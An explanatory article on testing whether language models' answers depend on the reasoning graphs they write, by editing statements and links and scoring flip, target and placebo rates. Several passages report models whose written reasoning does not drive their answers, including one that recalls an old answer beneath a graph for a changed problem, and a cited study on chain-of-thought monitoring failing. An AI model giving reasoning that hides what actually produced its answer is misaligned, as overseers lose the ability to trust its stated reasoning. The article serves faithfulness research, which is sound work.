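# Editing the statements and links in a model's reasoning graph to test whether its answer depends on them

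## What is a model-produced reasoning graph, and what would dependence on it mean?

A reasoning graph is a set of statements, called nodes, joined by directed links, called edges. Each edge shows that one statement supports, attacks or is used to derive another. A premise is a node from which, according to the graph, another node follows. Large language models can write these graphs when prompted, and a reader who sees a graph next to an answer will naturally assume that the model based the answer on the graph. Several research groups have begun to test that assumption by editing the graph. They delete a statement, alter a number or redirect a link, then check whether the model's answer changes as the edited graph implies it should.

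A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the text the model has already written. Chain-of-thought prompting uses this dependence by having the model write intermediate steps in ordinary prose before its answer. Those steps are faithful to the degree that they reflect what produced the answer. A correct answer does not show that the steps are faithful, because the model can reach it by a different route from the one it states.

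Free prose is poorly suited to such a test. It often contains redundant or merely stylistic text, as Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the Chain*, and this makes it hard to tell which sentences should affect the answer. A graph shows more clearly which statements rest on which others.

### Forms of stated structure

The simplest reasoning graph is a checklist. In one task that Somov and colleagues use, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight rubric entries true or false, and the grade follows directly from all the entries and their weights. A proof tree adds intermediate conclusions between the given facts and the hypothesis. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) train small models to write proofs in which each step gives a new statement and lists the statements it uses.

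A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, is more general than a tree because one statement may feed several later ones, and the only restriction is that no path of links leads back to its starting point. For arithmetic problems, Senatorov and colleagues have the model write a DAG with constant nodes, which hold quantities, and operation nodes, which name an operation and list its inputs. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) use DAGs for questions that require facts from several documents. Each node holds a sub-question, its answer and pointers to the supporting paragraphs, and an edge runs from one step to another only if the later step needs the earlier step's answer. If a step contributes to the final answer only through another step, a direct edge from it to the final answer therefore counts as an error.

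Argument graphs also have attack links. In *ArgLLM-App* (2026), a system for argumentative reasoning with language models, a graph consists of arguments, each with a base score between 0 and 1, and the support and attack relations between them. Its sample graph has evidence for and against the claim "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030", and further evidence for and against that evidence. A formal semantics then turns the scores into a confidence in the claim.

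### Premises that work only jointly

Suppose someone asks whether a truck may cross a bridge, and a model writes this graph:

- P1 "the truck weighs 18 t" and P2 "the bridge limit is 20 t" give C1 "the truck is under the limit".
- P3 "the bridge closes on Sundays" and P4 "today is Tuesday" give C2 "the bridge is open".
- C1 and C2 give the answer, "the truck may cross".

Each line is one inference from two premises, and neither premise supports the conclusion alone. The truck's weight is no reason to think it is under the limit unless the limit is also given. Ordinary edges cannot express this, because one arrow from P1 to C1 and another from P2 to C1 could mean either that C1 needs both premises or that either one is enough. If P2 is deleted, C1 loses its support in the first case but keeps it in the second. A hyperedge removes the ambiguity by using a single link from a set of premises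 to a conclusion, here from {P1, P2} to C1.

In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) define their graphs using premise sets. A step's premise set is a set of earlier steps that, together with the problem text, is sufficient to derive the step, but would not be if any member were removed. Read literally, this definition gives C1 an empty premise set if the question already states the weight and the limit, because C1 then follows from the question alone.

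A statement can also have several hyperedges leading to it. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for support as an alternation of OR and AND, in which any one hyperedge is enough but every premise in it must itself have support. If a weighbridge certificate independently established C1, deleting P1 should no longer matter. Rules with several conditions have the same structure in formal logic, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) equates deduction from them with path-finding in a directed hypergraph. Arithmetic DAGs can use plain edges because an addition needs all its inputs by convention. The support relation in *ArgLLM-App* connects arguments in pairs, so two premises that work only jointly would have to share a node.

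Argumentation theorists know this as the problem of telling linked premises, which support a conclusion jointly, from convergent ones, which support it separately. *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures* (Yu and Zenker, 2022) traces the distinction to Stephen Thomas in 1973. The usual tests are edits made as thought experiments. *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure* (Yu, 2025) lists versions in which the analyst declares one premise false, or suspends judgement on it, and then judges how much support the conclusion keeps. The result is sometimes unclear. For example, "His swimming suit is wet" and "his hair is plastered down" can reasonably be read as either linked or convergent support for "he's been swimming". Yu and Zenker also object that the tests require the analyst to judge an argument's strength in order to find its structure, when the structure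 should be analysed first. In an editing experiment, whoever works out which answer an edited graph implies must already have decided which premises are linked, which is settled by rule in arithmetic and formal proof but often left open in everyday argument.

### Before the answer, with it, or after it

Liu, Fu and Wu treat a reasoning graph as "an output artifact", distinct from the model's hidden reasoning process. The graph is text generated by the model or by a second model, and how it relates to the computation that produced the answer is an empirical question. The possible relations depend on when the graph was generated.

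In the faithfulness experiments of Senatorov and colleagues, the model writes the graph first and then its answer on a separate line. Because the graph is part of the text from which the model generates the answer, it can influence the answer. This makes the graph a candidate mediator, an intermediate structure through which the input is supposed to affect the answer. The order alone does not show that the answer depends on the graph.

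A model can also produce the graph and the answer as one object, for instance a graph whose final node contains the answer. Liu, Zhang and Lei note that a step can use only the prompt and the steps before it. Within the graph, the answer can therefore depend only on the part that precedes it, not on a justification that the model appends afterwards.

A program often builds the graph after the model has finished reasoning. *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (2025) presents a toolkit for converting finished chain-of-thought text into graphs. Kohli and colleagues split a finished trace into segments and have a model label which sets of earlier segments support each later one. A prompt in *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) gives the extracting model the trace and its final answer, and requires exactly one conclusion node, which must express that answer. A graph that follows this prompt will end in the given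 answer regardless of how the original model reached it.

A graph extracted after the model has answered cannot have caused that answer. It describes a text, or at best offers a hypothesis about what depended on what. To test the hypothesis, an experimenter has to change the sentence in the original text that corresponds to a node and let the original model continue from there. An experimenter can also give the edited graph to a model as a new prompt, but this tests how the model uses a graph it is given, not how it reached its earlier answer.

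### Valid, convincing, or depended on

Three properties of a reasoning graph are easy to confuse: whether it is valid (its statements are right and its conclusions follow), whether it convinces a reader, and whether the model's answer depended on it.

Validity can be measured when there is a reference graph to compare against. Liu, Fu and Wu tested nine models on the 2,417 development questions of MuSiQue, a question-answering benchmark that comes with reference decompositions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the reference almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.994 out of 1, when it was given the correct sub-questions and sub-answers and had to supply only the links. When it had to build the whole graph from the question and the documents, it recovered 89% of the reference links, while Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, recovered 34%. Links were especially hard to recover in graphs where parallel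 lines of reasoning merge, as they do at "the truck may cross". Qwen3-32B, for example, recovered 78% of the links in graphs without a merge and 45% in graphs with one. These scores probably understate validity somewhat, because they measure agreement with a single reference and a model might decompose a question differently but just as soundly.

Whether a graph or trace is convincing depends on who reads it. Kohli and colleagues had physicians label 305 segments of model-written reasoning about 40 real clinical cases, and asked language models to judge the same segments directly. The models flagged only between 4% and 41% of the segments that the physicians had declined to endorse. Those segments included hedged and partly true statements as well as false ones, so a lenient judge was bound to miss many of them. Even so, a judge that misses 96% of them is responding to something other than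 how well the statements are supported, and Kohli and colleagues think much of that is fluency.

A model can write a valid, convincing graph and still get its answer from somewhere else. Senatorov and colleagues took grade-school arithmetic problems and redefined the four operators in each, so that a plus sign might mean "add the two numbers and subtract 2". Their fine-tuned Qwen3-4B wrote graphs for these problems, and a program that executed the graphs under the new definitions got the right result for 44.29% of the problems. The answers the model wrote beneath its graphs were right for 0.20%, but 42.0% of these answers matched the solution to the original problem under ordinary arithmetic. The model seems to have built a graph for the new problem and recalled the answer to the old one. The redefinition exposed this because it made the recalled answer differ from the graph's result. On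 the unaltered problems the two would mostly have matched, and a reader could not have told from the output which one the model had used.

### Dependence as a difference under intervention

Telling the two apart requires an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes intervening on a variable as setting its value by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves other causal processes alone. In its example, someone sets the flame of a gas grill by pouring on kerosene and lighting it, whatever the position of the knob. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes an intervention that sets X to x as do(X = x). Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, define this operation as replacing the function that normally determines X with the constant x, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y in cases where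 X happens to equal x, whereas P(Y | do(X = x)) is its probability when someone makes X equal x.

Now let X be the question, M the graph and Y the answer. For a given question x, the answer causally depends on the graph if there are two graphs m and m\* for which

P(Y | do(M = m), X = x) ≠ P(Y | do(M = m\*), X = x).

The "do" is needed because the question influences both the graph and the answer. Across a thousand truck questions, graphs that contain "the truck is under the limit" will tend to accompany answers of "may cross" even if the graph has no effect on the answer, because the truck's weight in each question influences both. When an experimenter writes the graph in by hand, the question no longer influences the graph, so any remaining difference between the answers must come from the graph.

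Somov and colleagues set up their experiments this way and relate them to Pearl's front-door criterion. That criterion requires the input to affect the answer only through the mediator, which is in doubt here. The experiments do not need this assumption because the experimenter can set the graph directly. More importantly, the inequality above is a weak condition, since even a change to an absurd answer would satisfy it. Faithfulness also requires the answer to change to the one the new graph implies, so the scores for edits have to distinguish this change from any other.

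In the truck graph, do(P1 = "the truck weighs 24 t") puts the truck 4 t over the limit. Once the experimenter corrects C1 to match, or lets the model rewrite it, the answer should change to "the truck may not cross". Setting P1 to 19 t should change nothing. Setting it to 24 t should also change nothing if P4 already reads "today is Sunday", because the bridge is then closed to every truck. P1 is still a cause of the answer by the encyclopedia's definition, which requires only that the variable make a difference under some setting of the others, so one edit without effect does not rule out dependence.

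A more worrying reason the edit might have no effect is that the model can answer without using the graph. Suppose the question reads: "An 18 t truck arrives on a Tuesday at a bridge that has a 20 t limit and closes on Sundays. May it cross?" The graph still comes between the question and the answer, but the model can get the weight from either the question or P1. It can compare 18 with 20 directly and answer that the truck may cross, ignoring P1 whether it reads 18 t or 24 t. Such a route around the graph is a bypass. This particular bypass is unavailable if the question asks only whether the truck may cross and the weight appears only in P1. In that case, a model that still answers "may cross" after the edit has either guessed or failed to work out what the graph implies.

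## How are statements and links edited, and how is the effect scored?

Testing whether an answer follows its graph requires an edit with a known consequence. The chemistry-grading task of Somov and colleagues shows the usual procedure. In one example, the model marks seven of the eight rubric entries true and grades the student's answer 7. They then change one entry from true to false. The target answer is the grade that the edited graph implies, which is the number of true entries, now 6. They show the model the same question and student's answer with the edited rubric, and compare its new grade with the old grade and the target. In this example, the model writes 6. When the model's own rubric is wrong, they replace it with the correct one instead of corrupting it, and the target is the correct rubric's grade.

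Experimenters can only use tasks for which they can derive the target, the answer that should follow from the edit. They can do this for a rubric, which has a counting rule, and for an arithmetic graph, which a program can recalculate. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, change a value in a task's dependency graph and have a program replay the operations to get the new answer. They edit the task rather than a graph that the model wrote, but they derive the target in the same way. They point out that most natural-language tasks have no unique, verifiable answer after an edit.

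The edited graph is commonly given to the model either as a prefill or in a new prompt. Somov and colleagues use a prefill. They start the model's reply with the edited rubric, end the prefill with the words "Final grade", and let the model continue from there. A prefill is closer to the original situation because the edited text takes the place of the model's own text. In a new prompt, the graph appears as input from someone else, so the model may give it more or less weight. Prefilling requires control over the model's output, which providers of closed models often do not offer.

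### A catalogue of edits

Suppose the question about the truck is just "May the truck cross?", so the model has to get every fact from the graph, and the model may answer "cannot tell". Suppose the graph also contains an extra premise, P5 "the truck's papers give its weight as 24 t", which isn't linked to anything. The targets below assume that a conclusion counts only if its linked premises establish it, and that the experimenter recalculates everything downstream of the edit.

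| Edit | Change to the truck graph | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a node | Remove P1, "the truck weighs 18 t" | Cannot tell |
| Corrupt a node | Change P1 to "the truck weighs 24 t" | May not cross |
| Swap a node | Replace P1 with "the river is 40 m wide", from another graph | Cannot tell |
| Delete a link | Remove the link from {P1, P2} to C1 | Cannot tell |
| Reverse a link | Make C1 the support for P1 and P2 | Cannot tell |
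| Add a link | Make C1 rest on P1, P2 and P4 | May cross |
| Rewire a link | Make C1 rest on P5 and P2 | May not cross |

Corrupting a node usually gives the clearest test, because the edited graph implies a different definite answer. Deletion only removes a fact, and if the experimenter accepts only yes or no, it leaves no target answer to score against. A swap has the same logical effect as deletion here, but keeps the graph's length and layout.

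The size of a corruption also matters. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) adds small random offsets to the numbers in a reasoning step. This suits arithmetic, where changing an input normally changes the result, but in the truck graph a small offset can leave the answer unchanged. The paper tests each step both with the earlier steps intact and with them perturbed too. Using both conditions is useful because a model may be able to recompute the original number from intact earlier steps.

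Pahilajani, Trivedi and colleagues (2024) give an early catalogue of such edits in *GRS-QA*. They add, remove, rewrite and reverse links, and they add, remove and swap nodes, taking the new nodes from sentences that belong to other questions. The researchers, not the tested models, built the graphs from the supporting facts in three existing question-answering datasets (HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA). They put the graphs into the prompt in DOT, a plain-text notation for graphs.

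The edits made little difference. On two-step questions, where one fact leads to the next, GPT-3.5 scored 0.82 with intact graphs and 0.83 with edited ones, on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap between its answer and the reference. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.85 with both, and Llama-3-8B went from 0.83 to 0.80. Pahilajani and colleagues interpret the drops on some question types as a sign that models are sensitive to misleading structure, but the type they single out had only 14 test questions. On that type, GPT-3.5's share of answers judged correct fell from 0.79 to 0.71, a difference of one question, while Llama-3-8B's rose from 0.57 to 0.71.

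The nearly equal scores also do not show that the models ignored the graphs, because editing a link left all the original sentences in the prompt and did not change the correct answer. GPT-3.5 scored 0.80 on the two-step questions with the sentences alone, so the links could add little.

### Three ways to cut a link

Removing a link from a written graph often deletes only a label, such as "from P1" beside C1. Statement P1 remains, so a model that needs the truck's weight can still find it. The target answer is also less certain than when a statement is edited. Any sensible reader who sees a weight of 18 t and a limit of 20 t will conclude that the truck is under the limit, with or without the link. "Cannot tell" is the right answer only if the reader has agreed to treat unlinked premises as unusable.

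Rewiring C1 from P1 to P5 largely avoids this problem. The graph contains two conflicting weights, and only the link determines which one applies. The edit changes no premise, but it changes the target from "may cross" to "may not cross". Knowledge graphs are an easier case because their links themselves contain facts. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) removes single nodes, links or paths from a supplied graph and compares the answers. A link in such a graph can express a relation such as "is detected by", so deleting it removes information.

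For an ordinary support link, the experimenter can cut the connection in three places, and each cut tests something different.

Relabelling changes "C1, from P1 and P2" to "C1, from P2" and leaves the rest of the text alone. This tests whether the model follows the notation. If its answer stays the same, the model may still have used P1's content and ignored only the label. *GRS-QA* and *NoisyCausal* (2026) both edit links this way. *NoisyCausal* deletes, adds or reverses one to four links in a supplied causal graph.

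To test whether the model needs the content of the parent statement P1, the experimenter hides P1's text while the model writes C1, then restores it in case another conclusion depends on it. If the model still writes "the truck is under the limit", it guessed or found the weight elsewhere in the text.

Blocking attention changes the model's computation but leaves all the text in place. Attention is how a language model uses earlier tokens when processing the current one. An experimenter with access to the model's internals can set the attention from C1's tokens to P1's tokens to zero. This tests whether the model uses P1 directly when it produces C1. *METER* (2026) blocks attention between chosen pieces of text. Blocking the flow of evidence in the first 24 layers of Qwen3-4B lowered the model's accuracy on a causal-discovery task from 0.827 to 0.579.

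Even with this cut, information from P1 can still reach C1 through P2. The model processes P2 after P1, so its internal representation of P2 may already contain something about the truck's weight and pass it on to C1. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) prevent this by blocking all later text from attending to a sentence, in every layer. This cuts every link leaving the sentence at once, so to recover the separate links, they measure how much the model's token probabilities change in each later sentence. They acknowledge that the method makes the model process information unlike anything it normally encounters. Many edits to the text have the same problem.

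### Direct and total effects

An experimenter who changes P1 to 24 t must also decide what to do about C1. If C1 still reads "the truck is under the limit", the graph contradicts itself, and a model that answers "may cross" may be following C1. Correcting C1 by hand restores consistency, but the answer might then depend on C1 alone, so this version tests reliance on the edited graph as a whole and gives little evidence about P1 in particular. Alternatively, the model can rewrite C1.

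The choice between keeping C1 and regenerating it corresponds to a standard distinction in causal analysis. The direct effect of P1 on the answer "may not cross" is

P(no | do(P1 = 24 t, C1 = under)) − P(no | do(P1 = 18 t, C1 = under)),

where "no" stands for "may not cross" and "under" for the original text of C1. The total effect is

P(no | do(P1 = 24 t)) − P(no | do(P1 = 18 t)),

where the model writes C1 afresh in both cases. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, defines the two effects in this way for sequences of model calls and tool calls, and treats the difference between them as the effect that passes through later steps.

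In the truck graph, P1 affects the answer only through C1, so an answer that follows the links should show a large total effect and no direct effect. If P1 is edited while C1 stays fixed, the links predict that the answer will remain "may cross". An unchanged answer usually counts as a failure, but counting it as one here would penalise the model for following its graph. A change to "may not cross" suggests that the model used the weight directly instead of relying on C1.

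Holding later steps fixed can also create situations that hardly ever occur. In Mahale's simulated process, one step copies an earlier one 90% of the time. If the experimenter flips the earlier step and holds the later one at its old value, they create a combination that the process would produce only 10% of the time. A competent model that had just written "24 t" and "the limit is 20 t" would presumably write "under the limit" even less often.

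Letting the model regenerate its reasoning after an edit has a longer history in this field. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, inserted a mistake into one step of a model's prose reasoning, let the model continue from there, and then asked for its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) changed intermediate values and found that later steps changed too. But a model can also explicitly correct an inserted step instead of following it, and *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) separates these two cases. A correction restores the original answer even though the model has clearly processed the edited step, so the experimenter has to inspect the regenerated text as well as the answer.

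The two effects can differ considerably. In one problem that Bogdan and colleagues study, a model has to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It starts towards the wrong answer, 20, but in its thirteenth sentence it sets out to convert the number to decimal, which eventually leads to the right answer, 19. If the model has to answer straight after that sentence, the sentence seems unimportant, because the model hasn't done the calculation yet. If the model instead regenerates everything that follows, the sentence sharply raises its accuracy. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about blocking attention within a fixed text, where an early step can change the next one, and later ones through it, without much direct effect on the final answer.

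Bogdan and colleagues also compared their two methods across 20 reasoning traces from one model. Blocking attention to a sentence approximates its direct effect on another sentence, while regeneration measures its total effect. The two measures had an average correlation of only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where there is less room for indirect influence. Some of the disagreement must come from noise, but direct and total effects need not match even without it.

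An experimenter can split the effect of the input in the same way. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) changes an attribute of a patient's record while holding the reasoning text fixed, and has the model answer early. The direct effect was about 22% of the total effect for an attribute recording a query about thyroxine, and about 8% for the patient's sex. These percentages estimate how much of each attribute's influence bypasses the written reasoning, whereas an edit to P1 tests the influence that passes through it.

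### Flip rate, target rate and placebo rate

Let y be the model's answer before the edit, y\* its answer afterwards, and t the target. Over N edited items, the two basic scores are

flip rate = (number of items with y\* ≠ y) / N

target rate = (number of items with y\* = t) / N.

A relevant edit changes the answer that the graph implies. A placebo edit leaves that answer unchanged, for example by rewording P1 as "the truck's weight is 18 t" or by changing P5 when no link leads from it. The placebo rate is the share of placebo edits after which the model's answer changes. It should be close to zero for a model that follows its graph.

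In this example with invented numbers, an experimenter takes 100 graphs like the truck graph, with different weights and limits, and asks how much more weight each truck could carry across. The original answer for the 18 t truck is 2 t, and a relevant edit that changes P1 to 15 t makes the target answer 5 t. The experimenter runs each item three more times, once with the relevant edit, once with a rewording and once with no edit.

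| Second run | Same answer as before | Relevant edit's target | Some other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant edit | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Placebo edit | 55 | 2 | 43 |
| No edit | 90 | 1 | 9 |

The flip rate after relevant edits is 80%, which suggests stronger dependence on the graph than the target rate of 30% does. Half of the edited items produced an answer that neither the old graph nor the new one supports. The placebo rate is 45%, so any disturbance to the text seems to affect this model's answers, and 10% of them change with no edit at all. The best evidence that the model uses the weight in P1 is that it gave the target answer 30 times after the relevant edit and only 2 times after the placebo.

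The 50 other answers should be checked before being called unfaithful. When interventions failed in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, some of the failures came from mistakes in adding or copying, and others from shortcuts the model had learned for easy multiplications, such as those by 0 or 1. A model that subtracts 15 from 20 and writes 6 has used the edited weight but made an arithmetic mistake.

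Questions with only two possible answers hide this distinction. If the model can say only "may cross" or "may not cross", and every relevant edit reverses the implied answer, any change from an answer that matched the original graph produces the target answer. A model that changed its answer at random after 45% of edits would get a target rate of 45%. The placebo rate is then the main protection against mistaking instability for dependence.

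A low placebo rate proves little by itself, though, because a model that ignores every edit will have one. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) compares premise edits that preserve the answer with edits that change it, on the same 345 problems about which points in a graph can be reached. Between epochs 15 and 48 of training, accuracy rose from 79% to 97% after answer-preserving edits but fell from 63% to 21% after answer-changing edits. Testing only answer-preserving edits would therefore have made the model seem to become more reliable.

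A placebo should also go through the same editing process as the relevant edit. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) does this for pictures by running the image editor with an instruction to preserve the content, which exposes changes the editor makes even when none are requested. If a second language model writes the 24 t version of P1, the equivalent is to have that model rewrite P1 with the weight still at 18 t.

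Scores also depend on which items are included. Some experimenters keep only the items that the model originally answered correctly. Suppose these are 60 of the 100 above and include 24 of the 30 target answers. The target rate then rises from 30% to 40%, although the model's behaviour is the same. Pan and Pan show that the gap between the rate on the selected items and the rate on all items always equals Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1), where A is 1 if the model gives the appropriate new answer and C is 1 if its original answer was correct. Here that is (0.24 − 0.30 × 0.60) / 0.60, or 0.10. In their experiment with 1,000 arithmetic tasks, keeping only the correctly answered items raised GLM-5.3's score by 7.4 percentage points, and the gap was positive for all four model deployments they tested. Differences in the number of editable operations accounted for 42.8% of the GLM-5.3 gap, which suggests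 that the selection partly favours easier problems. They advise scoring every item whenever the target is known, as it normally is in experiments with a fixed rule.

The target rate also depends on how unreadable outputs are counted. If 10 of the 50 other answers contained no recognisable number, the rate would be 30% with those items counted as failures and 33% with them left out. Somov and colleagues, who extract answers by pattern matching, found that formatting failures caused most of the variation between training runs of one of their models. They also report a stricter score that requires the answer to match the graph both before and after the edit.

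### Random variation between runs

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. The unedited repeat in the example measures this variation. It should start from the same point as the edited run, so if the model regenerates everything after the edited P1, it should also regenerate everything after the original P1.

Mahale shows that without an unedited repeat, the comparison can make an irrelevant step appear to matter as much as a decisive one. His simulated process has a retrieval step that yields 0 or 1 at random, a tool call that copies the retrieval 90% of the time, and two steps that affect nothing. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the tool call. Suppose the outcome of the recorded run is 1. If the experimenter redraws an irrelevant first step and reruns everything after it, the average outcome is 0.5, an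 apparent effect of −0.5. Redrawing the decisive retrieval gives the same figure. Unedited repeats distinguish the two steps, because the average outcome is 0.5 whichever value the first step takes, but 0.95 when the retrieval is 1 and 0.05 when it is 0.

Mahale's remedy is to reuse the recorded run's random numbers after the edit, so that irrelevant steps have an effect of exactly zero. But the decisive retrieval also scores zero in about one run in ten, when the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval and their influences cancel. A zero from a single run therefore does not show that a step was irrelevant.

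Setting the sampling temperature to 0, as Somov and colleagues do, makes the model pick its most probable token every time. This removes the deliberate randomness, but the computation itself may still vary. According to Mahale, exact replay depends on whether the serving software gives the same result regardless of which other requests are in the same batch, and fixing the random seed does not solve that. Where variation remains, several runs per condition are better than one. Bogdan and colleagues generate 100 continuations with a sentence and 100 without it, then compare the two distributions of answers. This also detects changes that a single pair of runs would probably miss, such as an edit that lowers the chance of "may cross" from 95% to 70%.

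## Does the answer follow when a statement in the structure is changed?

The answer sometimes follows the edit, but the same model can follow edits on one task and disregard them on another. Somov and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence, having tested 12 open-weight models on four benchmarks. The largest, Qwen3-235B (235 billion parameters), gave the grade that an edited rubric implied 83% of the time. When they edited a value in its trace of a running program, it gave the implied result only 16% of the time.

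### Four structures with a fixed rule

In each of the four tasks, a fixed rule C determines the answer from the structure. If the experimenters replace the model's structure m with m\*, the target answer is C(m\*), so every edit has exactly one target answer.

| Benchmark | Structure the model writes | Answer | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Rubric entries for a student's chemistry answer, marked true or false | A grade | Count the true entries |
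| AVeriTeC | Yes-or-no answers to questions about a claim | Supported or refuted | A fixed function of the yes-or-no answers |
| TabFact | A query that checks a claim against a table | True or false | Run the query |
| CRUXEval | The values of a Python function's variables at each line | The function's return value | Finish the run from the values in the trace |

The earlier rubric example, in which the grade fell from 7 to 6, used Qwen-3 8B. The flipped entry credited the student with explaining how potential energy relates to ionization energy.

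Experimenters can edit an execution trace in a similar way. Suppose a function adds 1 to its input, stores the result as y and returns twice y. For the input 3, the model writes that y is 4 and answers 8. If the experimenters change y to 7, the target answer becomes 14. But the function and its input are still in the prompt, so a model that works from those will answer 8 again.

The rubric prompt states the rule, which is that the grade is the number of true entries. The fact-checking prompt requires only that the verdict be based on the completed checklist, and the model must infer the rule from a few worked examples. A "yes" can support the claim, as with "Did the minister say this?", or count against it, as with "Was the photograph altered?" A model that keeps its verdict after one answer changes might therefore be weighing the answers sensibly, but differently from C. The target is still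 unique, but missing it is weaker evidence of a bypass than on the rubric task.

If the model's structure matches the reference, Somov and colleagues damage it by changing one part. Otherwise, they replace it with the reference structure, which they call a correction.

In Somov and colleagues' example of a correction, Qwen-3 8B marked four of the eight rubric entries true for another student's work but gave a grade of 6. When it received the reference rubric, which has two true entries, it gave a 2. Somov and colleagues say that the model's original rubric supported a 6, but by their own counting rule it supported a 4. The model therefore followed the reference rubric but not its own.

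### Three scores and a misleading gap

Let y be the model's first answer and y\* its answer after the edit. Somov and colleagues calculate three scores:

- F_ID is the share of items with y = C(m), where the first answer follows the model's own structure.
- F_OOD is the share of items with y\* = C(m\*), where the second answer follows the edited structure. This is the target rate.
- F_Strong is the share of items that satisfy both conditions.

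ID stands for "in-distribution" because the model wrote that structure itself, and OOD stands for "out-of-distribution" because the experimenters altered that one. The correction example fails F_ID and passes F_OOD, so it fails F_Strong.

F_ID measures only agreement between the rubric and the grade. They can agree even if the grade doesn't depend on the rubric, since both may come from the same judgement of the student's answer. Of the two scores, only F_OOD involves an intervention.

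The paper mainly compares F_ID with F_Strong, and treats the gap F_ID − F_Strong as a measure of unfaithfulness. The gap can't be negative, because every item that counts towards F_Strong also counts towards F_ID. It can also be large even when the edit doesn't make the model less reliable. If a model follows its own structure and the edited one 80% of the time each, and its failures on the two are independent, F_Strong is 64% and the gap is 16 percentage points.

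A small gap can be equally misleading. On the table task, Gemma-2 2B has an F_ID of 0.04 and an F_Strong of 0.02. The gap is only 0.02 because the model almost never passed the first check.

The ratio F_Strong / F_ID is clearer. It gives the share of items on which the model followed the edited structure, among those on which it had followed its own. These are the ratios for six of the models under the standard prompt, with F_Strong and F_ID in brackets:

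| Model | Rubric | Fact-checking | Table query | Execution trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 0.39 (0.17/0.44) | 0.78 (0.60/0.77) | 0.73 (0.08/0.11) | 0.50 (0.13/0.26) |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.74 (0.68/0.92) | 0.77 (0.65/0.84) | 0.72 (0.21/0.29) | 0.33 (0.16/0.48) |
| Falcon-3 7B | 0.72 (0.55/0.76) | 0.87 (0.76/0.87) | 0.68 (0.15/0.22) | 0.63 (0.29/0.46) |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.83 (0.52/0.63) | 0.43 (0.31/0.72) | 0.68 (0.19/0.28) | 0.55 (0.30/0.55) |
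| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.77 (0.27/0.35) | 0.51 (0.26/0.51) | 0.85 (0.17/0.20) | 0.69 (0.22/0.32) |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.84 (0.70/0.83) | 0.22 (0.10/0.45) | 0.85 (0.56/0.66) | 0.20 (0.15/0.74) |

The ratio leaves out every item on which the first answer failed to follow the structure, and those items may be harder. Pan and Pan warn about a similar selection, so the ratio is best read alongside F_OOD, which counts all items.

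### How often the models followed the edits

On the rubric task, the evidence that models fail to update is weaker than the gap suggests. Averaged over the 12 models, F_OOD is only 0.05 lower than F_ID (0.58 against 0.63). The average gap is 0.18, mostly because F_Strong requires two successes. Qwen-3 8B followed the edited rubrics more often than its own, with an F_OOD of 0.71 against an F_ID of 0.63. One possible reason is that the second run is easier, since the prefill supplies a complete, well-formed rubric and the model only has to add a number. Prefilling the model's own unedited rubric would make the comparison fairer.

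Larger models mostly did better here. Llama-3.1 70B and Qwen-3 32B have ratios of 0.91 and 0.88, while Gemma-2 2B has 0.38. A very small model can make mistakes even when counting only eight entries.

On fact-checking, by contrast, the average F_ID is 0.70 and the average F_OOD is 0.55, and larger models don't consistently do better. Falcon-3 3B has a ratio of 0.88, well above Qwen-3 14B at 0.53 and Qwen-3 32B at 0.59. Somov and colleagues suggest that models use their world knowledge and tend not to revise a verdict once they have chosen it. This would fit a pattern of more knowledgeable models keeping their verdicts more often, but differences between model families make the pattern hard to establish.

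With only two possible verdicts, a coin toss would reach the target half the time. Qwen-3 8B reached it 41% of the time and Llama-3.1 8B 31%. Random instability cannot easily explain scores below one half. These models must often have kept the old verdict or given no readable verdict.

Unreadable verdicts are probably the main explanation for Qwen3-235B's result. Its fact-checking accuracy was 0.40 under the standard prompt, 0.04 under a longer prompt and 0.00 under the longest. A model could do better by guessing, so something must have gone wrong with the form of Qwen's output. The ratio of 0.22 in the table is therefore poor evidence of whether the model relies on the checklist. The same is true of Llama-3.2 3B on the table task, where it scored 0.28 when it answered directly and 0.00 when it had to write a query first.

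The scores on the table task are hard to interpret for another reason. F_OOD is higher than F_ID for most of the models, at 0.49 against 0.28 for Qwen-3 8B and 0.77 against 0.66 for Qwen3-235B. Many of the models' own queries probably would not run, whereas a reference query will. The query language also requires every query to end in "=True" or "=False", so a model might sometimes get the right answer by repeating that ending without working through the rest of the query.

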